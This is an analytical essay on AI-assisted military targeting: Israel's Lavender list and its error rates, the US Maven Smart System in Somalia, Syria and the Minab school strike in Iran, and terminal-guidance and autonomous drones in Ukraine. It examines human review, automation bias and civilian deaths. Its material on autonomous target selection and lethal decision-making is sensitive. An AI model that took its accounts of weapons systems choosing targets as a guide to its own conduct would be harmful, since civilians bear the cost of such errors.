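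A larger uncertainty is that the sample may not have represented the list. B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number changed constantly with the threshold. He said the army attacked people with lower scores on days when it didn't have enough targets. Suppose that 90% of the 15,000 highest-scoring people were militants, and that lowering the threshold added 22,000 people, of whom only 70% were militants. The list would then contain 1,500 errors from the first group and 6,600 from the second, or about 22% of the names. Staff who sampled only the first group would still have reported 90% accuracy.

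The 90% figure also depends on who counted as a Hamas operative. One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defense workers. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally broad definition, they would have counted a marked civil defense worker as a correct result, even though he may not have been a lawful target.

These figures do not count wrongful strikes. By mid-December, the IDF had struck about 22,000 targets, including tunnels and rocket launchers. Even if every target had been a different person on Lavender's list, about 15,000 people on the list would not have been targeted. Some were never found at home, and others presumably survived because the expected civilian harm was too high. +972 Magazine also reported that some strikes hit a house when the target was not there, so even a correct identification could lead to a mistaken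 attack.

Even a strike on a correctly identified target may be unlawful, because the expected harm to civilians may be excessive. The limits on civilian deaths may therefore matter more than Lavender's accuracy. Suppose 100 strikes each kill the target and three bystanders, and 10 of the targets are civilians marked by mistake. Avoiding those 10 strikes would save 40 lives, while reducing the average number of bystanders killed per strike from three to one would save 200.

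### The rules that commanders changed

+972 Magazine's sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander. B. said the limit for junior militants fell to five after a week and later rose again. Mimran told the Post that the acceptable ratio in 2014 was one civilian for one high-level militant. The IDF said it weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage separately for each target.

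Two people told the Post that analysts had needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but that the IDF cut this to one at the outset of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which supports B.'s account unless this person was B. The Post also reported that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. That range is compatible with B.'s 20 seconds if he was describing the quickest category of target during its quickest period.

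Software could also generate the estimate of civilian harm. The soldier's unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Its analysts estimated how many people were in a district from the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower, then divided that by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed a green light and the case could go to a commander. But Gaza had little electricity for charging phones. If 60% of the residents had stayed and only a third of their phones were working, the formula would have given 20% and a green light, and the commander could not have detected the mistake even by examining the number carefully.

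The IDF told the Post that its tools had, if anything, minimised collateral damage and made the process more accurate. Others have concluded that the technology was not the main problem. David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, warned against jumping to conclusions without independent access to the systems. He told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch similarly told +972 Magazine that how the army used the systems depended on human decisions.

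The original Lavender story already included the lowered thresholds and the limits on civilian deaths, although this is sometimes treated as a correction of it. The software also mattered, because a policy of bombing junior operatives at home would have been very difficult to carry out on this scale without a way to generate their names. B. said that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked these operatives and did not know who they were.

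### Three explanations for a fast approval

A 20-second approval could be a case of individual automation bias if the analyst was supposed to look further. The analyst could instead have been following an order to treat the machine's output as sufficient, or colleagues could already have checked the name thoroughly, leaving only a brief confirmation. The review time alone can't distinguish these explanations. A long review would not prove much either if the analyst spent it rereading the data Lavender used.

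Other records could separate them:

| | Written orders | File-access records | Result of planting wrong names in the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Individual automation bias** | Require a full check | Analysts leave contrary evidence unopened, or open it and approve anyway | Many get through, and some analysts catch far more than others |
| **Order to accept the output** | Require only the male check | Hardly anyone opens the underlying intelligence | Almost every wrongly marked man gets through, whoever reviews him |
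| **Earlier checks** | Require a full check before the final approval | Somebody opened the intelligence on each name earlier | Few reach the final reviewer |

It would also help to know whether analysts began to reject many more names as soon as the army demanded more evidence. If they did, that would suggest that the earlier order had kept them from rejecting more.

The testimony mostly supports the second explanation. B. called the short check a protocol, and other sources said they had no duty to do more. B. also knew about the 10% error rate and said he had "zero added value as a human", whereas the airline pilots in Mosier's experiment seemed unaware of how much they relied on the warning. Israeli personnel in the replica-interface experiment were also warier of software than of human officers. But officers who helped to kill civilians have an obvious motive to say they were following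 orders, and without the written orders it is hard to know how much they exaggerated.

If the IDF's directives did require an independent examination of every name, then officers who checked only for a man's voice were breaking the rules, and their supervisors either failed to notice or allowed it. The IDF's defence of its procedure therefore shifts blame to its own analysts unless their account of what they did is false, and the IDF has denied much of it.

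Some officers clearly had discretion. One told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He was still responding to the same pressure for more targets that B. described. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, suggests that automation bias, pressure for quantity and fatigue probably all contributed to the hurried reviews.

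The third explanation has less support. By checking several hundred names, the army learned roughly how often Lavender was wrong, but not which of the other names were wrong. The rule requiring one piece of human intelligence would have been a real earlier check wherever analysts followed it, and the "target room" might have been a real later one. The reports don't establish how many of the people Lavender marked went through either check.

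A more thorough check was probably feasible, but it would have slowed the campaign. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If 100 of them had worked eight hours a day on vetting alone, they could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 names and finished in about 23 days. Five hours each would have taken more than seven months. One source defended the shorter check by saying that a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time.

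Commanders who knowingly accepted a 10% error rate were deciding how many wrongly marked people they were prepared to attack. This was not automation bias in the strict sense, because they were not mistaken about the machine's accuracy. But if they lowered the threshold and still assumed 90% accuracy without taking a new sample, they were relying on Lavender more than the evidence warranted. Senior officers may not have known when they were relying on a machine. According to the Post, the intelligence reports they received did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from a human analyst's.

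Later disclosures have mostly concerned the technology. An Associated Press investigation of internal company data found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the week of the October attack (Fortune, 2025). In September 2025, Microsoft ended Unit 8200's access to its Azure cloud services after the Guardian reported that data from intercepted Palestinian phone calls had helped identify bombing targets. IDF documents that Haaretz obtained in 2026 describe onboard drone software that detects and classifies targets. None of them shows how long analysts spent on Lavender's recommendations or how many they rejected. In February 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) still described reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts as the main source of information on the system.

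## Maven and American targeting from Somalia to Iran

American forces were using AI to look for targets well before the war in Gaza. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which trained software to recognise people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir took its place. The name Maven now refers both to these recognition algorithms and to Maven Smart System, Palantir's larger decision-support system, which uses their output. The algorithms' accuracy at recognising a truck does not measure how well the whole system picks targets.

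### From a detection to an approved strike

Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports in one program. When an algorithm detects a possible target, a user can move the detection into a "workflow", where military leaders consider it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this in a video that Palantir posted in March 2026. He said staff had previously moved detections by hand across eight or nine systems (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, CNN).

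The system can also suggest targets and help staff rank ways of attacking them, down to the fuel and munitions required (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). A commander decides whether to strike and can draw on a military lawyer's advice. Software of this type can then write the order in the right format and send it to the unit, according to *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown's CSET (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026).

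Some of the time this saves was previously wasted on copying coordinates from one screen to another, which requires no judgement. But each handover may also have given another person a chance to look at the target.

Language models such as Anthropic's Claude are a recent addition, and accounts of their role differ. Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarises relevant documents. Lyngaas's sources say that tools like Claude sifted data to flag potential targets in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. That figure may be the output of the whole system, since Albergotti writes that language models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. Even if Claude only summarises documents, it has some influence, because an officer who reads only a summary can't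 tell what it left out.

Anthropic refuses to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded in March 2026 by designating the company a "supply chain risk" (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026).

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

In the best-known claim for Maven Smart System, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 people at the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters at Fort Bragg, did targeting work in 2022 that had required 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, went further and said that the 20 had outperformed the 2,000.

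This comparison of two staffs nearly 20 years apart is not an experiment. The staff of 2,000 was supporting a full invasion, and communications and sensors improved in many other ways before 2022. The corps's process was also relatively simple, since Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe planning air strikes as significantly more complex than the Army's cycle for artillery and missiles. The corps's first test of the software, in August 2020, "did not go especially well", and the system took about two more years to become central to the corps's targeting.

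A large saving in labour is still plausible, but the ratio compares only staff numbers, so it doesn't show whether the smaller team chose the wrong target more or less often than the larger one.

Whitworth also said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, while 2,000 people would each have two hours. Many candidates are presumably easy to dismiss, which would leave more time for the others. An army could also keep some of the staff it no longer needs for targeting as reviewers. With 200 people, a tenth of the old staff, each decision could take 12 minutes.

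### What an accuracy of 60% means

Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that soldiers in the corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven and less than 30% for Maven in snow. Recognising a tank in an image is a much narrower task than deciding whether a person is a lawful target. The comparison also leaves out how long the soldiers took and how often they or the software mistakenly identified a tank that wasn't there.

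A machine that is worse than people at this task can still help them, depending on how they use it. Suppose 100 tanks appear in a set of images, soldiers find 84, Maven finds 60, and their misses are independent. If the soldiers search all the images and also look at Maven's detections, they will find about 94 tanks. If they only check what Maven has marked, they will confirm about 50. An army that adopts the software to save labour will be tempted to have soldiers check only Maven's detections.

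The early versions were much worse. *Point, click, destroy* reports that algorithms tested in Somalia in 2017 labelled clouds as flying school buses, and that a year later in Afghanistan they mistook trees for people. According to a Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, more than half of the detections in this period were wrong. That figure measures false detections, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of tanks found. Airwars adds that accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain like western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change the landscape.

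Speed was the software's clearer advantage. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven might have reduced civilian deaths if it made shepherds easier to notice. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) looked for signs of this in Somalia, where the software arrived in December 2017, according to Manson. Airwars, a British group that records reports of civilian harm, published the analysis with The Intercept in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the analysis's main figures, and dividing them produces the last row of the table.

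| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher average toll per strike, which could be due to chance. If 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

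Maven might still explain the increase in strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster, but the rules for strikes changed first. In early 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more. The strict rules applied for about two-thirds of Shabibi's "before" period, and the looser rules applied for all of the "after" period.

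Amnesty International's strike counts, which AFP reported in March 2019 in a story carried by SpaceWar, show that the surge came before Maven. Amnesty counted 34 strikes in 2017 after the declaration, more than in the previous five years combined. That is just under four a month, and the rate was almost the same in 2018, Maven's first full year in Somalia, when Amnesty counted 47. The rate rose again in early 2019, with 24 strikes in two months. An order from 2017 does not obviously explain that second increase, and Maven may have contributed to it.

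Maven is very unlikely to have affected the first strikes after it arrived in Somalia. According to Lawfare's review, the special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. Only later, with a contractor's help, did they find that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles, the review says. Somalia was partly a test site. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts.

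The counts depend on who collected them and which allegations they include. According to Airwars' database page, *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, so the organization collecting the data changed partway through the "after" period. Airwars estimates that declared or likely US actions killed 91 to 167 civilians over almost 19 years. Shabibi's minimums add up to 104 for four years alone, presumably because they include strikes that Airwars attributes to the United States with less confidence.

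A longer baseline also weakens the idea that strikes became more harmful. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* summarises an earlier Airwars report that counted at least 134 alleged civilian deaths in 276 strikes and ground operations during Trump's first term. The report appears to have counted at least 59 deaths in 67 operations during the Bush and Obama years. If so, the rate fell from about 88 deaths per 100 operations to about 49.

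Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He doesn't claim that Maven caused the rise in deaths, and he acknowledges the changes in the rules. His conclusion is fair, though the same data would also be consistent with a modest benefit that the looser rules outweighed. A list of the strikes that used Maven would let researchers compare strikes with and without it in the same period and under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

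### The car in Barisha

In Shabibi's account of one strike in Syria, a correct detection still led to civilian deaths. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm worker named Barakat home from an olive press. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Both friends died and Barakat lost his right arm.

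The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened another review after an NPR investigation but never released the results, so there is no agreed account of who was in the car.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, so it isn't clear that its advice was wrong. The mistake was to conclude that a vehicle so close to the raid was a threat, and by Shabibi's account the commander made the decision to attack. But because of the detection, he had to make a decision in the middle of a raid that he might otherwise never have faced. The shepherd's case shows that the same ability could help to spare somebody. In both cases, the software didn't show what the person it had detected was doing there, which was the most important question.

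### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran.

Published death tolls differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) of Reuters, citing Iranian officials, report more than 175 children and teachers killed, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180. These three tolls are compatible, but Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168 dead in total, more than 100 of them under 12. Some reports may have confused the number of children killed with the total number killed. The Decoder's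 figure, an estimated 120 children, is the lowest. UN investigators initially found Iran's numbers credible, according to Just Security.

The school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separated it from the base by 2016 at the latest. The school had a website and was active on social media. Yet according to a New York Times report cited by The Jerusalem Post, the US Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target, and CENTCOM used that data to create the coordinates.

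According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, an American analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times later, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

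The New York Times reported that the images used were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, after the wall had gone up, and were probably recent enough to show that the building was no longer part of the base. Somebody still had to notice this and correct the database.

At least two more checks could have caught the mistake. Albergotti's sources say human reviewers would have looked over the targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Another check, target vetting, is optional under American doctrine. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but whether CENTCOM skipped it is unclear.

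Neither check would necessarily have helped. Albergotti points out that reviewers who saw only the old database entry and a current photograph would have had little reason for doubt. They needed to compare the photograph with older ones or search for the place online. An interviewee in The Intercept (2026) said the proper procedure was to corroborate the target with other intelligence and assess the civilian presence "as near real time as possible". Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence shows the United States failed to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires.

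### Old records or too little time

Albergotti's sources, who are former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blame the people who built the target lists. They say the base was a deliberate target, one that planners had chosen in advance, probably from a list the United States had compiled over decades. They say current AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. They also say software would probably have avoided this mistake, since a scan of Iranian business listings was enough to reveal the school.

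The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. General Erik Kurilla, the former head of CENTCOM, said that the command had built a system to strike over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, with the capacity to do more. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that the number of targets struck passed 3,000 within days, and that the means of keeping human review over lethal decisions were underfunded.

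The pace on 28 February cannot explain why the database was wrong, because the analyst's note was already about seven years old. It might explain why the last checks failed, but if planners chose the targets in advance, they could also have checked them in advance. At half an hour per target, just over 30 people could have checked 1,000 targets in the two days before the attack. Finding 30 suitable people may have been harder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that even in 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. He also said that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

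A faster pace of strikes also turns more of the errors in a database into strikes on the wrong buildings. Suppose 1% of the entries wrongly describe a civilian building as military. On average, a campaign that hits 100 targets will hit one such building, and a campaign that hits 3,000 will hit 30, even if reviewers are equally careful in both. An army that speeds up its strikes therefore needs a more accurate database to keep the number of these mistakes constant.

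The two explanations are compatible, but the evidence for the faulty database is much stronger. Reporters have traced how that error survived, whereas the claim that reviewers had no time rests on the overall pace. It is also unclear whether AI had any part in choosing the school. Albergotti writes that the initial speculation about AI "turned out to be wrong", but Lyngaas later reported that its role was still unknown. If Maven proposed or ranked the site using the same database, checking the proposal against that database would not have revealed the error.

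Albergotti's sources make a good case that AI could have helped, but the procedure they describe made this unlikely. Software that compares satellite images was available, but reviewers usually sent it a target only after noticing something odd themselves. It would make more sense to run the software on every target and have people review the anomalies. Suppose it flags 90% of the wrong entries and 5% of the correct ones. With 3,000 targets, of which 30 are wrong, it would flag about 176. Checking each of those for half an hour would take 88 hours, compared with 1,500 hours for all 3,000. Three wrong entries would still be missed, and probably more if reviewers came to treat an unflagged target as safe.

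### The unpublished investigation

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school. An initial internal inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible. On 13 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that CENTCOM had appointed an officer to conduct a formal investigation. CENTCOM received the officer's findings in April, according to CNN.

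In May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that the investigation was nearly finished and had been complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. His description is hard to reconcile with Amnesty's finding that a wall had separated the school from the base for at least ten years. In July, an official told CNN that the investigation had been delayed for further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

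Other officials told CNN that CENTCOM had completed only part of its standard review and halted the inquiry before a full assessment, according to Libertarian Institute's *CENTCOM ‘Locked Down’ Investigation Into Strikes on Iranian School* (2026). About two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings in a letter quoted by Egypt Independent, writing that there was "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting". The Pentagon had not released the findings by 16 September, according to Military Times. The detailed account of what went wrong therefore comes from journalists' sources, who may know only part of the story or want to protect their own agencies.

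### "Humans make decisions"

The Pentagon says that people decide whom to attack. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee. Cooper wrote in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI could cut processes that took hours or even days to seconds. A Pentagon official told CNN that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of AI. The official also cited the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons to support the claim that a human has always been in the loop, but as Horowitz pointed out, the directive contains no general requirement for a human in the loop.

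Hegseth's statement may well be true of every strike described here. A commander called in the attack at Barisha, and officers presumably approved the target in Minab. But those officers would have approved the school as readily as a real naval building.

Policy in 2026 has mainly favoured speed. The Pentagon's AI strategy for the year calls for an "AI-first" force, and the deputy defense secretary has written that Maven Smart System will become a program of record, which secures its place across the military. NPR reports that the office Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians has shrunk dramatically under Hegseth. He also criticised "stupid rules of engagement" soon after the war began. As in Somalia, the software and the degree of care commanders demand have changed at the same time, so their effects will again be hard to separate.

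Witnesses raised these problems on 16 September before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", because the person pressing it may lack the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation. She wanted systems tested under realistic time pressure, including whether operators can interrupt them. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that small changes in the input to statistical AI can produce very different outputs, and that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation.

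The commission opened with an example from Kirkuk, Iraq, where in 2004 Army squad leader Nick Ellison met two young men who were firing a machine gun from a car. He looked one of them in the eye, saw panic, and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A database could not have supplied that judgement. But Ellison was close enough to see the man's face, and a commander who approves a missile strike from a distant headquarters never is, with or without AI.

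Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cautioned the commission against treating AI as the source of every problem. He said that AI can also help verify intelligence and detect changes in images, and that people set the acceptable level of civilian harm before any system runs. He also asked to what extent the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

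Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved, but the military may currently be unable to do so. On one night in February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets. A strike that night killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq, and the US military later sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

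## Drones that finish the attack themselves in Ukraine

Once a commander has approved a target in Maven, a missile can fly to the coordinates without further help, but small attack drones in Ukraine have mostly needed a pilot to steer them by radio until impact. The radio link often fails just before then, so Ukrainian companies sell last-stage guidance modules, which take over for the last few hundred metres and keep the drone flying towards the target the pilot chose. Some drones reportedly also search for and choose targets, which is a much bigger step, but officials and manufacturers tend to call both kinds "AI drones".

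### Why the link fails near the target

Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap aircraft whose pilots steer by watching live video from an onboard camera. The commands and video both travel by radio, so an enemy can cut the connection by broadcasting a stronger signal on the same frequencies.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 study by the American think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers. It describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses 300 metres in about 11 seconds, so the jammer has little effect if software can steer the drone for that long.

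The link can also fail without jamming, as a hill or building may block the signal when the drone descends. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian regiment, told Business Insider that steep dives sometimes disconnect drones controlled through Starlink satellites (relayed in Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*). Even a working link may be too slow. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds, in which a vehicle moving at 40 km/h travels 22 to 33 metres.

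Last-stage guidance doesn't help a drone that loses its link before the pilot has found a target. A Ukrainian manufacturer described this problem in 2024, when Russia was placing jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group.

Both armies also use drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. The cable limits the drone's range but keeps the pilot in control until impact. An army facing jamming therefore has an alternative to letting software steer the drone in its last seconds.

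### An attack after the link failed

*Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, from the Vietnamese outlet VTC News, describes an attack near Borysivka, a border village under Russian control. A reconnaissance drone had seen signs that a Russian drone crew was moving into abandoned warehouses. Two Ukrainian pilots attacked with ordinary drones, but jamming brought both down. A third pilot, Lipa, then flew a semi-autonomous drone called Bumblebee to the site. His navigator compared the video with a digital map and confirmed the building. Lipa locked on to it and flipped a switch that handed control to the drone.

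Bumblebee dived, and near the ground it lost all contact with the two men. Its software kept the building in view and kept adjusting the drone's course and speed. Another drone filmed it hitting an outside wall and exploding. It is unknown whether the explosion hurt anyone.

After a lock, the software has to find the same object in each new video frame and turn its position into flight commands. A module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law takes over for the last 500 metres. One algorithm tracks the target, a second flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (NPR, 2026) describes a test the company showed NPR, in which the target was an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. The pilot selected the car, saw a red flash that confirmed the lock, and let go of the control stick.

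After the pilot locks onto a target, the software keeps tracking that object but does not check whether the reason for attacking it still holds. Bumblebee's software tracked a building that was attacked because the crew was thought to be inside. If the crew had left, or a civilian had walked in, nobody could have called the drone off.

That period gets longer as the technology improves. At 100 km/h, a drone that locks on from 500 metres flies for 18 seconds after the last human decision. CSIS reports locks from up to 2 km in the best conditions, which would mean 72 seconds. Locking on from farther away protects the drone from larger jammers, but it also leaves more time for a car to stop beside the target.

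Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and shells can also be in the air for a minute or more, so a locked drone can be seen as an ordinary weapon with better aim as long as it keeps its lock. If it loses its target, it may fly to something else, whereas a shell usually lands near where the crew aimed. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 lock on to an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to ISW.

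### Drones that search for their own targets

A drone that searches for its own targets also has to do the pilot's job. It must find an object, decide what it is, and attack it without anyone having seen it first.

In the clearest reported case, Russian drones reportedly detected, classified and selected targets themselves and needed no operator to authorise the strike. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert observed a group of six whose wings were different colours, apparently so that they could recognise each other. ISW reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 such drones a day, in test groups of two to six.

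Wreckage can show that a drone carried the equipment for this, but not easily whether the drone chose a particular target. ISW's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (2025) adds that Russian operators can fly a drone called the V2U, which may be the same model, over a mobile phone network. Some attacks that looked autonomous may therefore have had a pilot.

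Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, Operation Spider's Web, was somewhere between the two methods. Ukraine said that when some drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along planned routes, and that their warheads went off automatically when they detected a target. People had chosen the bases and the routes. Parked bombers are also among the easiest targets for such software, because they are large, have distinctive shapes and stand where few civilians go.

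Avoiding civilian targets is much harder on roads. Suppose that 100 vehicles pass along a supply road, 5 of them military, and that the software recognises 90% of the military vehicles but mistakes 2% of the civilian ones for military. On average, it would pick out 4.5 military vehicles and 1.9 civilian ones, so about 30% of its targets would be civilian. CSIS lists civilian cars and minivans among the target types that one Ukrainian module can identify. Soldiers use such vehicles, but identifying a minivan does not show whether the people inside are soldiers or civilians.

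An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says that AI helps select and recognise targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian logistics that Ukrainian units show on video. "Helps" could mean anything from drawing a box on a pilot's screen to choosing the target alone. The article also warns that a drone sent 200 km on its own could develop an error and endanger friendly forces or civilians. The Ukrainian arms makers' council quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Рої дронів та "розумна" навігація* says that a commander or operator still makes the final decision to fire in most combat systems, but it does not describe the exceptions.

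### Interceptors

The case for autonomy is stronger when the target is another drone. If an interceptor flying at 300 km/h meets an attack drone flying at 180 km/h head-on, they close at 133 metres a second. If the target becomes visible on camera at 500 metres, less than four seconds remain before they meet. With a link delay of two or three seconds, a pilot would have time for perhaps one correction.

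The Fourth Law told CSIS that it eventually wants to place sentry drones in front of trenches, where they would watch the sky and launch themselves at incoming FPV drones. A soldier who spots an FPV drone 300 metres away, approaching at 100 km/h, has about 11 seconds before it arrives, and the sentry needs some of that time to take off. The soldier would make the real decision earlier, when switching the sentry on. Patriot's automatic mode made the decision earlier in much the same way.

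It is reasonable to accept more false alarms when intercepting drones than when attacking a building, because a mistaken interception usually destroys an unmanned aircraft, while a missed drone may kill people below. This no longer holds if the software can mistake a crewed helicopter for a drone, as Patriot's software mistook a Tornado jet for a missile.

Ukraine was using semi-autonomous interceptors by June 2026, according to Kasapoglu's *Ukraine Military Situation Report* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Modern warfare! The Ukrainian army seeks to use drones* reports that companies use data collected in different weather and at different times of day to train software for intercepting air targets. It also reports a Defence Ministry claim that the technology has made it possible to shoot down more than 260,000 enemy drones. The figure does not show how many of those drones pilots would have hit without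 the technology.

### Does last-stage guidance raise the hit rate to 80%?

CSIS claims that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. All the main figures come from interviews.

| Type of flight | Claimed success rate | Who gave the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most cheap FPV missions | 10–15% | Front-line operators |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Front-line operators |
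| Without autonomous navigation | 10–20% | Military and company interviewees |
| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | Military and company interviewees |

CSIS says that several interviewees from different organisations agreed that the last two figures were correct. It describes no flight records, sample or audit, and some of the companies it interviewed sell guidance modules. The interviewees' agreement is some evidence for the figures, but they may all be repeating the same estimate.

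CSIS also describes a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits only if the manual rate is near 20%. The improvement would be seven- or eightfold from a manual rate of 10%, but only 1.4- to 2.7-fold compared with highly skilled pilots. Guidance may therefore mainly let an average pilot do better than an expert, which would still be valuable to an army short of experts.

It is also unclear whether the percentages are shares of locks or of launches. If 40 of 100 launched drones crash, lose their link or find nothing, and 45 of the other 60 hit after a lock, the success rate is 75% of locks but 45% of launches. "Hit" is a loose term too, because operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", which may leave a tank damaged but usable.

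A unit could run a direct test at little cost by fitting the same module to 40 drones and randomly choosing which 20 pilots may switch it on. If 3 of the 20 manual attacks and 15 of the 20 guided ones succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from about 35 to 85 percentage points. Soldiers might object to leaving the module off, but most of their drones don't have one.

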